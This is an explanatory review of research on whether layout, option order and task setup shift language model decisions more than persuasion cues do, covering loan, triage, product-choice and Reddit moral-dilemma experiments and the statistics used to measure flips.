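# Whether and why surface formatting moves language model outputs more than persuasion does

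## What counts as formatting, what counts as persuasion, and how shifts are measured

A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. People and businesses use these models to make or prepare decisions, such as which product to recommend, whether a loan application meets the rules, or which of two summaries is better. Researchers have found that these decisions can change when only the presentation of the question changes, such as the order of the possible answers, and also when someone adds a persuasive sentence, such as a claim that experts recommend one option. Researchers disagree about which affects models more, partly because they mean different things by "formatting", "persuasion" and "more".

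In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave models an application to refinance a home loan, along with the lender's rules. The rules require a credit score of 680 and the applicant has 672, so the right answer is to deny. A researcher can test how firm that answer is by changing one thing in the request and seeing whether the answer changes. This kind of controlled change is called a perturbation.

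| Kind of change | What the researcher might do to the loan request | Evidence about the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Surface formatting | Set out the facts as a table instead of a paragraph, or label the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B | Unchanged |
| Option order | List "deny" before "approve" | Unchanged |
| Task setup | Ask for the explanation before the verdict, or move the instructions to another part of the prompt | Unchanged |
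| Paraphrase | Ask "Does this applicant qualify?" instead of "Should the bank approve this loan?" | Unchanged, if the rewording keeps the meaning |
| Framing | Write "paid 9 of 10 bills on time" instead of "paid 1 of 10 bills late" | Unchanged, but seen from another side |
| Emotional appeal | Add the applicant's account of a family about to lose its home | Usually unchanged, though a story can hint at facts |
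| Authority or social proof | Add "a senior underwriter recommends approval" or "most lenders approved this applicant" | May grow |
| Reasoned argument | Add a reason, such as an error that the credit bureau has admitted | Grows, if the reason is sound |

Task setup includes how the model is told to reach a decision, as well as layout. *AgentFairBench* (2026) varies the request in its loan task while keeping the applicant's file the same. One version asks the model to decide directly, another to reason step by step first, and another to simulate a debate about the case between an advocate and a sceptical reviewer. A changed answer is not always a fault here, since a model that reasons first may catch a mistake, but it would be a fault if only the order of "approve" and "deny" had changed.

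Whether a persuasion cue (a short addition meant to push the decision one way) adds evidence depends on the decision. Under the mortgage rule only the listed criteria count, so other lenders' opinions are irrelevant, but other people's opinions may be relevant when choosing a product in a shop. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had models choose between two products that matched on price, rating and specifications, and added to one of them a sentence such as "Chosen by over 1,000 customers" or "Recommended by audio experts." A sensible human shopper might take either sentence as a sign of quality. The paper distinguishes these informative cues from pure framing, as when one listing says "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and the other says "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". Those two sentences state the same fact, so any preference between them comes from presentation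 alone. Some studies include a wider range of cues. The nudges in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) include a best-seller claim and an expert recommendation, but also free shipping, which improves the offer itself.

Moral judgments raise the same difficulty. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) added sentences such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" to accounts of personal conflicts posted on Reddit. A model that then blames the narrator more may be responding to rhetoric or using the views of people who know the situation. Emotional stories can carry information too. Chun and Elkins wrote theirs to have no bearing on the lending criteria, but they note that a real hardship story might suggest financial instability, which a lender may properly consider.

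The comparison is therefore uneven. A model that changes its answer because the options were swapped is inconsistent on any view, but one that moves toward an endorsed product may be gullible or may be reasoning well, and the size of the shift does not show which.

The labels also differ between studies. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, sort prompt variations into nonsensical strings, changes of presentation that keep the meaning, and socially meaningful additions such as urgency or claims of rank. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva use "protocol" for task setup and "surface" for deleting a sentence, changing an irrelevant detail like the weather, or adding an irrelevant remark. None of these surface edits changes the layout, so their results don't show how bullet points or punctuation affect outputs.

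### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the tokens of the request into lists of numbers, passes these through many layers of calculation, and ends with a score for each token that could come next. A standard formula turns scores into probabilities. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) states it for a choice among k listed answers with scores z₁ to zₖ:

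pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T)]

Here pⱼ is the probability of answer j, and T is the temperature. Raising T spreads the probabilities out, and lowering it concentrates them on the top answer.

If "deny" scores 1.2 and "approve" scores 1.0, with T = 1, denial has a probability of about 55%, and anything in the prompt that raises the "approve" score by 0.3 makes approval more likely than denial. If the scores are 4 and 1 instead, denial has a probability of about 95%, and the same increase only lowers it to about 94%. How easily a decision flips depends partly on its decision margin, which is how strongly the model favoured its choice over the next best before the perturbation.

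A chatbot draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. Because each draw is random, two runs of the same prompt can end in different decisions. Researchers can also compare the probabilities of the answer labels directly, without having the model write an answer. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) notes that the label with the highest probability can differ from the answer the same model would write out.

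The scores come from training, which usually has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Instruction tuning then trains it on examples of requests and good responses. A model with only pretraining failed to follow Chun and Elkins's loan-style protocol 68.3% of the time, compared with 0.2% for instruction-tuned models. Instruction-tuning datasets present many tasks through varied prompt templates, which is why Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, find it odd that tuned models should be so sensitive to wording. In preference training, people compare or rate responses, and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback.

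Many experiments on form and persuasion concern model judges, which are language models that grade, compare or rank texts. Hua and colleagues give their judge a question, the correct answer and another model's response, and ask it whether the response matches the answer in meaning. Other judges pick the better of two texts or give each a score. A judge that tends to prefer the first text it is shown, or a text with a positive review attached, biases every ranking that relies on it. Researchers therefore study judges as well as using them to take measurements.

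Since September 2026, companies have also offered typed decision models. Tang and Zheng define these as models that take a situation, one or more questions and a list of allowed answers to each question from the user, and return a probability for every answer without writing any text. TypeSafe released one, Jev, in early access on 15 September. Jev can choose among named options, rate something on a scale, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, TypeSafe's founder Almeida (2026) contrasts Jev's training with preference training. Jev's training aims for calibrated decisions. For example, answers given a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time (AI Engineer, *Jev CEO*, 2026).

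Rivals soon followed. Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, reported on 6 October that OpenAI had released a service with the same three question types. In November, *XDecideBench* (2026) compared eleven typed decision models, including models from Cloudflare, Perplexity and Microsoft. *Decision Models* (2026) describes two ways to build such a model. Some systems read the scores of the answer tokens in an ordinary language model, while others add a separate component that scores the answers. TypeSafe has not published how Jev works internally.

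Typed decision models suit this research because researchers can see the probability of an answer fall from 90% to 70% even when the answer stays the same. Researchers also don't have to extract the answer from written text, a step where scoring can go wrong. However, presentation can still affect these models. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) reports that TypeSafe itself acknowledges that the order of the choices can affect Jev's answer.

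### Measuring a shift

Put 100 loan applications to a model twice, once plainly and once with a perturbation. Let a be the number of decisions that flip from deny to approve, and b the number that flip from approve to deny. With n applications in all:

flip rate = (a + b) / n

directed shift = (a − b) / n

The flip rate is the share of decisions that change, in any direction. The directed shift is the net change in how often one particular outcome, here approval, occurs. The directed shift cannot exceed the flip rate, and equals it only when every flip is toward approval.

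If reordering the answers flips 20 of the 100 decisions, ten each way, the flip rate is 20% and the directed shift is 0. The bank approves as many loans as before, but twenty applicants get a different answer. If an endorsement flips 12 decisions, all toward approval, the flip rate is 12% and the directed shift is 12 points. Reordering is therefore the larger influence by flip rate, but has no effect by directed shift. An applicant who wonders whether her result was luck should care about the flip rate, while someone trying to increase approvals will care about the directed shift.

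To measure a directed shift, the researcher must also name an outcome. If the options are two summaries in random starting order, a steady pull toward the second position favours neither summary overall, so researchers can detect it only by comparing results by position. Agrawal and Mamidi (2026) did this in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* and found that the second position gave a summary an advantage of 6.11 percentage points in Jev's probabilities.

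The noise floor is the share of decisions that change when a model runs the identical input again, and it varies a great deal between models. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each unaltered dilemma three times, and the three verdicts disagreed in 4% to 13% of cases, depending on the model. Their "surface" edits flipped 7.5% of verdicts, which is hard to tell from chance. The same figure would be far above the noise floor for Perplexity's typed decision model, which Agrawal and Mamidi found changed at most 0.08% of its choices on an identical repeat. Random flips go both ways and cancel on average in the directed shift, but they all count toward the flip rate. A study that reports flip rates without a noise floor therefore makes weak perturbations look stronger than they are.

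Counterbalancing means presenting every order equally often, so that order effects cancel in the average. Buecheler and colleagues placed the product with the cue first in exactly half of the trials, and gave each of the two products the cue equally often. This keeps the effect of position out of the estimate for the endorsement, but it can also hide that effect. A model that always picks the first product will choose each product half the time and appear indifferent, even though swapping the order would reverse every decision.

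Position can also affect how much persuasion a study can detect. Geng and colleagues gave models two conflicting instructions and put a phrase, such as a claim of urgency, before one of them. In preliminary tests, compliance with the instruction carrying the phrase varied about nine times as much when that instruction came second as when it came first. They therefore always put the phrase before the second instruction and ran each pair of instructions in both orders. Their estimates of persuasive strength apply to phrases in that position, where effects are easier to detect.

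The comparison text must be chosen as carefully as the cue. A hardship story makes the prompt longer, and length alone might change a decision, so Chun and Elkins compare it with a neutral passage of nearly the same length, such as one about a botanical garden. They also raise the credit score from 672 to 700, which should change the denial to an approval. Without that check, a model that gave the same answer to everything would look perfectly robust. Agrawal and Mamidi add a note that leaves the source of each text unspecified. On summaries, this note alone lowered Jev's probability for one of the two candidates by 4.72 points. An experiment that compared a cue only with a request with no added text would count such a format effect as persuasion.

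Their main endorsement test moves the favourable feedback from one text to the other. It measures the difference between endorsing one text and endorsing the other, which will usually be larger than the effect of adding one endorsement to a plain request, so flip rates from the two designs are not directly comparable.

To compare changes that start from different rates, Chun and Elkins use Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two proportions p₁ and p₂:

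h = 2·arcsin(√p₁) − 2·arcsin(√p₂)

With angles in radians, a rise from 50% to 60% gives h of about 0.20, a small effect by the usual rule of thumb. A rise from 85% to 95% is also ten points but gives about 0.34, because proportions near the ends of the scale vary less by chance. h uses only the two totals, so it is a form of directed shift. If the model in the 100-decision example initially approved 50 loans, h is about 0.24 for the endorsement and 0 for the reordering. Choice rates also cannot distinguish between strong cues once each succeeds in nearly every trial. Buecheler and colleagues avoid this problem with a price-equivalent, the extra price at which the model chooses a product carrying the cue only half the time.

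### Three views of the comparison

The view that form matters more than persuasion rests partly on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, which measured flip rates. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts, while persuasion cues changed 10.8%. Chun and Elkins found that emotional stories hardly changed decisions under explicit rules, whereas other work had shown that models are sensitive to prompt format. However, Chun and Elkins did not test formatting on the same cases.

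Agrawal and Mamidi provide much of the support for the opposite view. Favourable reader feedback moved choices toward the endorsed text in all three typed decision models and on all three tasks, whereas the effect of position varied by model and was close to zero in one. Their argument depends on directed shifts and how regularly these recur. Because they tested endorsements, which may count as evidence, their results do not contradict the finding that hardship stories fail.

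On the third view, measurement distorts the comparison. Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring programs that mark correct answers wrong when they are worded unexpectedly. They tested varied templates on questions with known answers and did not test persuasion. If they are right, the effect of form in older benchmark studies is smaller than reported, but the effect of an endorsement does not change.

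## The case that layout, order and task setup matter more

Swapping two answer options gives a model no reason to change its decision, whereas telling it that most people disagree with a story's narrator might. If models change their decisions more often after edits like the swap, presentation affects them more than persuasion does. Researchers have shown since 2023 that format and order can change a model's answers. The direct comparison with persuasion is newer and rests mostly on one study of moral dilemmas.

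### Early findings on format and option order

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tested the effect of layout alone. They wrote rules that generate many layouts of the same prompt by varying whether a field label such as "Passage" is in capitals, whether a colon or a line break follows it, what separates the fields, and whether the options carry letters or numerals. The task and the worked examples in the prompt stayed the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and calculated the spread, which is a model's accuracy with the best layout minus its accuracy with the worst.

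The median spread was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. On a task that asks which type of stereotype a short passage contains, removing the colons after the words "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Larger models were also sensitive to layout. Across 320 layouts, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points, while OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

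These effects followed little pattern. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points with one layout, a different layout reversed the lead by at least two points 14% of the time. Sclar and colleagues also changed the layout one element at a time. Over three successive layouts, accuracy kept rising or kept falling in about a third of cases, the same as if the three were in random order. A developer therefore can't expect to find a good layout through small improvements, or expect a layout that works well on one model to work well on another.

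Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023), in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, similarly measured how option order affects accuracy. They tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT, an older OpenAI model, on five sets of questions and found gaps of roughly 13 to 75 points between the best and worst orders. The smallest gap was GPT-4's 13.1 points on logical deduction questions, where its accuracy was normally 92.3%. On abstract algebra, GPT-4's gap was 53 points.

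The researchers chose the order of the options for each question knowing the right answer, so the top score counts every question the model gets right in at least one order, and the bottom score counts only those it gets right in every order. A gap of 13 points means that order decides whether the model is right on about 13% of questions. One random reshuffle would change accuracy much less, because questions gained and lost would largely cancel. The questions where order mattered also tended to have more than one plausible answer, by the models' own assessment. When the researchers asked the models whether more than one option could be a highly probable answer, the models answered yes for over 94% of these questions.

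Sclar and colleagues' 76-point spread is also the gap between the best and worst formats, while persuasion experiments usually report the effect of one cue or an average over a few. The effect of a single formatting change is a fairer comparison with persuasion. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by comparing the probabilities of the allowed options, 11% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points. When they matched the model's written answer instead, 24% did, so some of the measured sensitivity depends on the scoring method.

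### Option order in 2026 models

LLaMA-2 and InstructGPT are old models, but *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) reports a much larger test on recent ones. It used the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), a set of 58,492 questions about social groups. In one item, the model reads only that a neighbourhood is split between rich and poor residents, and must say which of them use drugs. It can name either group or choose "can't answer", which is correct because the text doesn't contain that information. The researchers gave twelve models every question twice, with the first two options swapped the second time, and counted how often the chosen answer changed. They ran one model, Qwen3.5-9B, with and without reasoning (a long stretch of written working before the answer).

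| Model | How it answers | Flip rate across the eleven BBQ categories |
|---|---|---|
| Von | Typed decision model, built to ignore order | 0.0% |
| Jev | Typed decision model | 0.1–2.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | Reasons, then writes a letter | 2.5–6.4% |
| Clef | Typed decision model | 5.4–9.5% |
| Nimble-9B | Qwen3.5-9B retrained to give one letter | 13.2–25.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Writes a letter | 14.4–27.8% |
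| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | Writes a letter | 17.9–26.7% |
| Laya | Typed decision model | 22.2–32.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning on | Reasons, then writes a letter | 40.2–67.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Writes a letter | 38.3–72.6% |

Chance explains little of this, since about 0.5% of decisions changed when the researchers reran ten of the configurations. Flipped answers also had lower confidence than stable ones in 79 of 82 comparisons, which fits what Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found about close calls.

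Von's rate is zero by design, because an option's position in the list cannot affect its score. Jev's low rate comes partly from abstaining. On questions the text doesn't settle, it chose the "can't answer" option 99.5% of the time, and a model that always abstains has almost no answers to flip. Still, Von shows that a developer can remove order sensitivity from multiple-choice decisions.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues also tested the labels alone, swapping the letters on the wealth and poverty questions while leaving the options in place. This changed none of Von's choices and 0.2% of Jev's, but 7.5% of Clef's and 8.7% of Laya's. Swapping only the letters is a surface formatting change in the strict sense. Sensitivity to letters accounts for much of Clef's sensitivity to order, because swapping two options in a lettered list also changes each option's letter.

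Most of these models are small or specialised, but order also had a small effect on five large current models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent these five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. When the models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest effect of a candidate's apparent race or gender on the same rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, though the difference between the two figures is within the margin of error. Rewording the instructions had no detectable effect.

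Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, found far larger effects when models had to give a binary verdict. Huang presented moral dilemmas to ten frontier models in 23 configurations, for a total of 1.35 million trials. Sometimes the question was whether the model approved of an action, and sometimes whether it opposed it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. The bias is

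b = p₊ − p₋

and a consistent model scores 0. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off scored −0.91, where −1 is the most extreme value possible. It tended to say "no" when asked whether it approved and "no" again when asked whether it opposed.

Huang also reversed the printed order of "yes" and "no", which split this figure into −0.70 for the word itself and −0.21 for its position. GPT-5.6 Luna looked consistent on the same test, at −0.08, but with neutral labels and every order balanced, it leaned toward the affirmative verdict by 0.42, whether that verdict meant approving or opposing. Every configuration had at least one such bias, although Claude Opus 5's were all small at maximum reasoning.

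### Form and persuasion on the same moral dilemmas

None of those experiments included persuasion. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested both on the same kind of material, so their study is the main evidence for the argument. They collected 2,939 posts from early 2025 in which Reddit users describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post. They could blame the narrator, the other person, both or nobody, or answer that the post left out too much to decide.

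A fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote eleven variants of each story. Three were surface edits, such as dropping a sentence. Two changed the viewpoint, one to a first person without the forum's slang and the other to a neutral third person. The other six added persuasion cues. Three pushed blame toward the narrator, who expressed guilt, reported that others disapproved, or admitted to behaving this way before. Three pushed blame away, with the narrator claiming to be justified, reporting others' support, or saying that the other person always acts like this. The researchers compared each new verdict with the most common verdict from three runs of the original story, for a total of 129,156 comparisons.

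They then changed the task setup. The standard prompt asked for a verdict followed by an explanation. One alternative asked for the explanation first. Another kept the story in the user's message but moved the instructions into the system message, a separate part of the prompt where developers put standing instructions. The last gave the model only the story, and another model sorted the free-form reply into one of the verdicts.

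| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (noise floor) | 3.9% | 6.2% | 13.4% | 9.8% | 8.3% |
| Surface edits | 7.3% | 7.1% | 8.2% | 7.6% | 7.5% |
| Persuasion cues | 12.1% | 10.7% | 10.6% | 10.0% | 10.8% |
| Viewpoint shifts | 17.2% | 22.8% | 27.0% | 30.2% | 24.3% |
| Explanation first | 21.0% | 13.0% | 27.0% | 30.0% | 22.8% |
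| Instructions in system message | 39.0% | 11.0% | 19.0% | 21.0% | 22.5% |
| Free-form answer | 47.0% | 53.0% | 51.0% | 69.0% | 55.0% |

Asking for the explanation first flipped about twice as many verdicts as the persuasion cues did, although it added no information about the conflict. These figures are pooled across models that differed widely. Moving the instructions flipped 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude's, and neither of the two milder setup changes flipped many more of Claude's verdicts than the persuasion cues did.

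The noise floor in this table is higher than the flip rate expected from chance. It counts a story whenever any one of three runs disagrees with the others, whereas a flip means that one new run disagrees with the majority of three. A story whose verdict comes out differently one time in ten would count toward the floor 27% of the time but would flip by chance only about 12% of the time. So the surface edits may have had a small real effect, and the persuasion cues exceed chance by more than the gap between 10.8% and 8.3% suggests.

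The persuasion cues were fairly weak and unreliable. The most effective cue, reporting that others disapproved, raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Self-justification was meant to protect the narrator but backfired, raising that share by 1.9 points. In one story, a man questions his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. At first, three of the four models blamed nobody. After Gemini replaced his closing question, whether he was wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across all the stories, the three cues meant to protect the narrator turned 1,404 verdicts against the narrator and 938 in the narrator's favour.

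Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as a sign of poor credibility. But some of the backfire may come from lost evidence of remorse rather than a dislike of self-defence. Gemini, which wrote the variants, was told to remove any statement that contradicted the new cue. In one published example, it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up" before adding the self-justification. A reader may reasonably think worse of a narrator who no longer shows regret.

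Changing the task setup also moved verdicts in a consistent direction, towards blaming the narrator less. Without instructions, models blamed the narrator alone in 9.2% of cases, compared with 38.2% under the standard prompt, and often gave supportive advice instead of a judgement. The study's counts imply that under the two milder setup changes, models cleared 940 narrators they had blamed under the standard prompt and newly blamed 295. Over 9,600 judgements, that is a net shift of nearly 7 percentage points, compared with about 4 points for the three cues meant to increase blame. Task setup therefore had the larger effect on this measure too, though by a smaller margin than on flip rates.

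Verdicts flipped most where the models were already unsure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran 200 of the original stories fifteen times each and measured how widely the verdicts scattered with normalised entropy:

NE = −(1/log K) × Σ pₖ log pₖ

K is the number of possible verdicts (five here), and pₖ is the share of runs that gave verdict k. NE is 0 when every run agrees and 1 when the runs divide evenly among all five verdicts. To avoid using the same run twice, they calculated NE from fourteen of the runs and compared flips with the remaining one. The correlation between NE and flipping ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek (the paper's abstract gives a higher range, 0.37 to 0.71). Their fitted model predicts that 15% to 25% of verdicts flip at an NE of 0.05, and 35% to 55% at an NE of 0.4.

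### Whether reasoning helps

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four reasoning models on whether their verdicts changed with the prompt format. Two of the comparisons are reasonably clean because the reasoning model shares its base with an ordinary one, and in both, reasoning made verdicts only slightly more consistent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict under the standard, explanation-first and system-message prompts in 67.8% of cases without extended reasoning and 69.2% with it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 58.6% and 61.3%. OpenAI's o3-mini was much more consistent than GPT-4.1, at 78.4% against 58.9%, but those two models differ in more than reasoning.

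The models' written reasoning partly explains this. In 58.3% of cases, the model had already taken a side within the first third of its analysis. Verdicts were less stable on stories where models checked their own conclusions under all three prompts (37.9% agreement) than on stories where they did no checking (76.2%). Different models tended to check themselves on the same stories, so hard stories seem to cause both the checking and the instability. The lower agreement is therefore probably not evidence that checking does harm.

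Mozo Quesada and colleagues found that turning off reasoning cut Qwen3.5-9B's flip rate from 40–67% to 18–27%. They conclude that the reasoning process produces the instability. I would not generalise from this model, and their own results give grounds for caution.

 

gpt-oss-20B also reasons before it answers, and it was among the steadiest models in the test. Qwen3.5-9B with reasoning on answered "yes" to almost every question in another part of the audit, whatever the question was, which points to a fault particular to that configuration. The researchers also left it out of their repeat runs, so it has no noise floor. Huang's results are mixed too: Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at maximum reasoning, while GPT-5.6 Luna kept its preference for the affirmative verdict at every level of reasoning effort.

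### Whether the comparison is fair

The main weakness of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's comparison is that the two sets of rates come from different samples. The rates for persuasion cues come from all 2,939 stories, where 55.6% of the original verdicts blamed the other person. Those verdicts flipped only 8.9% of the time when the story was changed. The task-setup rates in the table come from 100 unaltered stories, which the researchers chose so that GPT-4.1's first verdicts were split equally among the four main types. Verdicts that blame nobody (54.0% flipped) or both sides (50.6%) are therefore much more common in that sample.

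The measured gap between explanation-first prompts and persuasion cues is a factor of 2.1, and the make-up of the sample could account for a large part of it, perhaps nearly all. Averaging the flip rates of the four verdicts equally, as in the balanced sample, gives about 36%. Weighting them as in the full set gives about 25% if the three less common verdicts are equally frequent, and about 18% if nearly all the rest are verdicts against the narrator (which flipped 29.8% of the time). The same perturbation would therefore look 1.4 to 2 times as strong in the balanced sample. This calculation is only a rough guide, because the rates by verdict are too high to fit the study's overall rate of 12.4% for changes to the story.

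The balanced sample would also have a higher noise floor than 8.3%, since it contains more uncertain cases, and the study gives no separate floor for it. Each model's task-setup rates come from only 100 stories, so GPT-4.1's 39% has a margin of error of about 10 points. A fair test would apply persuasion cues and setup changes to the same stories and compare both with the same noise floor.

Some of the setup changes altered more than one thing at once. The system-message version moved the instructions and also shortened the definitions of the verdicts, so its 22.5% combines the effects of position and paraphrase. The viewpoint shifts rewrote the stories but also changed the instructions and used different answer labels, such as "At_Fault" in place of the forum's abbreviations, so part of their 24.3% may be due to task setup.

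The 55% for free-form answers is the least secure figure. Two people who sorted a sample of the replies agreed with each other 67.8% of the time, but with the sorting model only 47.5% and 55.9% of the time. The model labelled 40% of the replies "no verdict", while the two people gave that label to 15% and 19%. Agreement was much better on the simpler question of whether a reply blamed the narrator, so the fall in blame is more credible than the flip rate. Huang's experiment suggests that free-text replies can be classified reliably when the prompt asks for a decision. When Huang asked models to state a decision in their own words, two model judges from different families agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and the decisions matched the models' numerical ratings well (a median correlation of 0.87). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's free-form prompt didn't ask for a decision, so a reply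 that offers advice instead of a verdict doesn't clearly show that the model's judgment changed.

The study also provides little evidence about layout, since its surface edits didn't change typography. If those edits count as a test of superficial form, the results favour the view that persuasion matters more, since the persuasion cues flipped 10.8% of verdicts and the surface edits flipped 7.5%. The evidence that punctuation and labels matter comes from Sclar and colleagues and from Mozo Quesada and colleagues, who didn't test persuasion.

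## The case that emotional appeals fail where rules decide

The Reddit dilemmas came with no rules, so each model had to decide how much a narrator's guilt or regret should count. Lenders and hospitals often have written rules. Chun and Elkins tested whether an emotional story can change a decision that such rules already settle, and found almost no effect.

The researchers wrote nine cases in which the model acts as a loan underwriter, a triage nurse or a grade appeals officer. The table's last column gives the change in approvals (or in patients given priority) when an emotional story replaced neutral text.

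| Case | Key facts | Answer under the rules | Shift, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage | Credit score 672, minimum 680 | Deny | +0.4 |
| Small-business loan | Debts take 45.2% of income, limit 40% | Deny | +0.4 |
| Refinancing | Score 695, debts take 32.1% of income | Approve | 0.0 |
| Breathing complaint | Blood oxygen 96%, normal pulse | Wait | −3.1 |
| General malaise | Blood oxygen 98%, normal pulse | Wait | 0.0 |
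| Clear distress | Blood oxygen 89%, threshold 92% | Prioritise | +0.1 |
| Late exam appeal | 48 hours late, no documents | Deny | 0.0 |
| Missing final | Only a roommate's letter as proof | Deny | 0.0 |
| Failed upload | System log confirms the failure | Approve | −1.6 |

Besides the minimum score, the mortgage rules cap debts at 40% of income, require stated income to match tax documents within 5%, and exclude hardship stories from consideration. The applicant's income is verified and debts take up 38.5% of it, but the low credit score alone is enough for a denial. The right answer is "deny" whether the applicant's passage is an emotional plea or neutral text whose length is within 10% of the plea's. The model should approve only when the score rises to 700.

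The stories came in three levels of intensity and two styles, fluent prose and clipped fragments. Chun and Elkins ran every version 20 times on eight models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4.1 Fast, and got 16,564 usable answers.

Overall, the stories produced a directed shift of −0.1 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.4; Cohen's h 0.003). Decisions differed in 194 of 6,734 matched pairs (2.9%), with 88 flips toward approval and 106 away from it. In the six cases where the right answer is a refusal, approvals rose by at most 0.4 points in any one case, so the overall average does not mask a sympathy effect there. The largest shift, in the breathing case, went against the patient.

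When the evidence itself changed, 82.2% of responses were correct, so the models were not simply repeating one answer. The 17.8% that were incorrect call for some caution, because a model that fails to use a new credit score may be unaffected by a sad story for the same reason.

Chun and Elkins attribute the flips to random sampling, but their companion run at temperature 0, where sampling adds little randomness, doesn't fit that explanation well. Its directed shift was also −0.1 points, but its flip rate was 6.3%. The run used a somewhat different set of six models, which may be the reason. Swapping one irrelevant passage for another may also tip some decisions each way, much as reordering the options can.

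### How to show that an effect is absent

A study can fail to find an effect because there is none or because it collected too little data. An equivalence test helps distinguish between the two. The researchers choose a range of effects too small to matter, here 3 points in either direction, and check whether the 95% interval lies inside it. The interval here runs from −1.7 to +1.4, so the data rule out an average shift of more than 3 points at that level of confidence.

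The Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₀₁ = P(data | no effect) / P(data | some effect)

Chun and Elkins obtained a Bayes factor of 18.7 in favor of no effect. Someone who started out thinking an effect was as likely as not should end up about 95% confident that there is none. The Bayes factor depends on the assumed size of the effect, which they based on studies of framing in humans. If they assume effects a third as large, it falls to 6.2, and the same person ends up about 86% confident. The data are therefore strong evidence against an effect as large as those found in humans, and weaker evidence against a small one.

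Both calculations cover only these nine cases. Running each case 20 times measures the models' behaviour on that case more precisely, but provides little evidence about how they would handle a new one.

### Taking away the instruction to ignore the story

The main prompt labels the story inadmissible and includes an instruction to ignore it, so the result could simply show that the model followed that instruction. Chun and Elkins therefore ran many variations.

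| Version | Directed shift, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | −0.1 | −1.7 to +1.4 |
| No instruction to ignore the story | +1.0 | −2.5 to +4.6 |
| No rule against stories, and the story placed among the facts | +2.4 | −1.1 to +5.8 |
| Answer in free text | −0.8 | −4.2 to +2.8 |
| Two reasoning models | −1.4 | −9.3 to +6.5 |
| Stories written to be as persuasive as possible | +0.6 | −3.6 to +4.8 |
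| Three borderline cases | +2.3 | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Five immigration cases | +0.8 | +0.4 to +1.1 |
| Base model | −2.1 | −17.6 to +13.9 |

The models still showed no clear effect without the instruction. Chun and Elkins describe these variations as practically equivalent to zero because the estimates fall within 3 points, but an equivalence test requires the whole interval to fall within that range. Only the main experiment and the immigration cases meet this requirement. A shift of 4 points remains possible without the instruction, and a shift of 5 points remains possible when the rule against stories is also removed.

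For the more persuasive stories, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 27 texts that used heightened emotion, hints at evidence, or authority and social pressure. None of the three approaches moved approvals by more than 1.2 points on average. The paper also reports a flip rate of 43.2% for these stories. But about a third of all decisions in the benchmark are approvals, so pairing unrelated answers at random would give a flip rate of about 44%. The reported rate more likely comes from mismatched pairs than from stories that changed nearly half the decisions while barely moving the average.

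The borderline cases show where a story might influence decisions. In one, a student has finished 40% of an assignment and the rule asks for "substantial progress". The story raised approvals by 8.2 points (interval −1.5 to +17.9), with increases of 50 points for Llama-3-8B and 36.8 for Grok 4.1 Fast. In another, a loan applicant scores exactly 680 and only just meets the other limits, and every usable answer was an approval, with or without the story. Chun and Elkins treat the student's case as a lead to follow up because its effect is the largest of many comparisons. The result still fits the idea that a rule best shields a decision from emotional appeals when the rule needs no interpretation.

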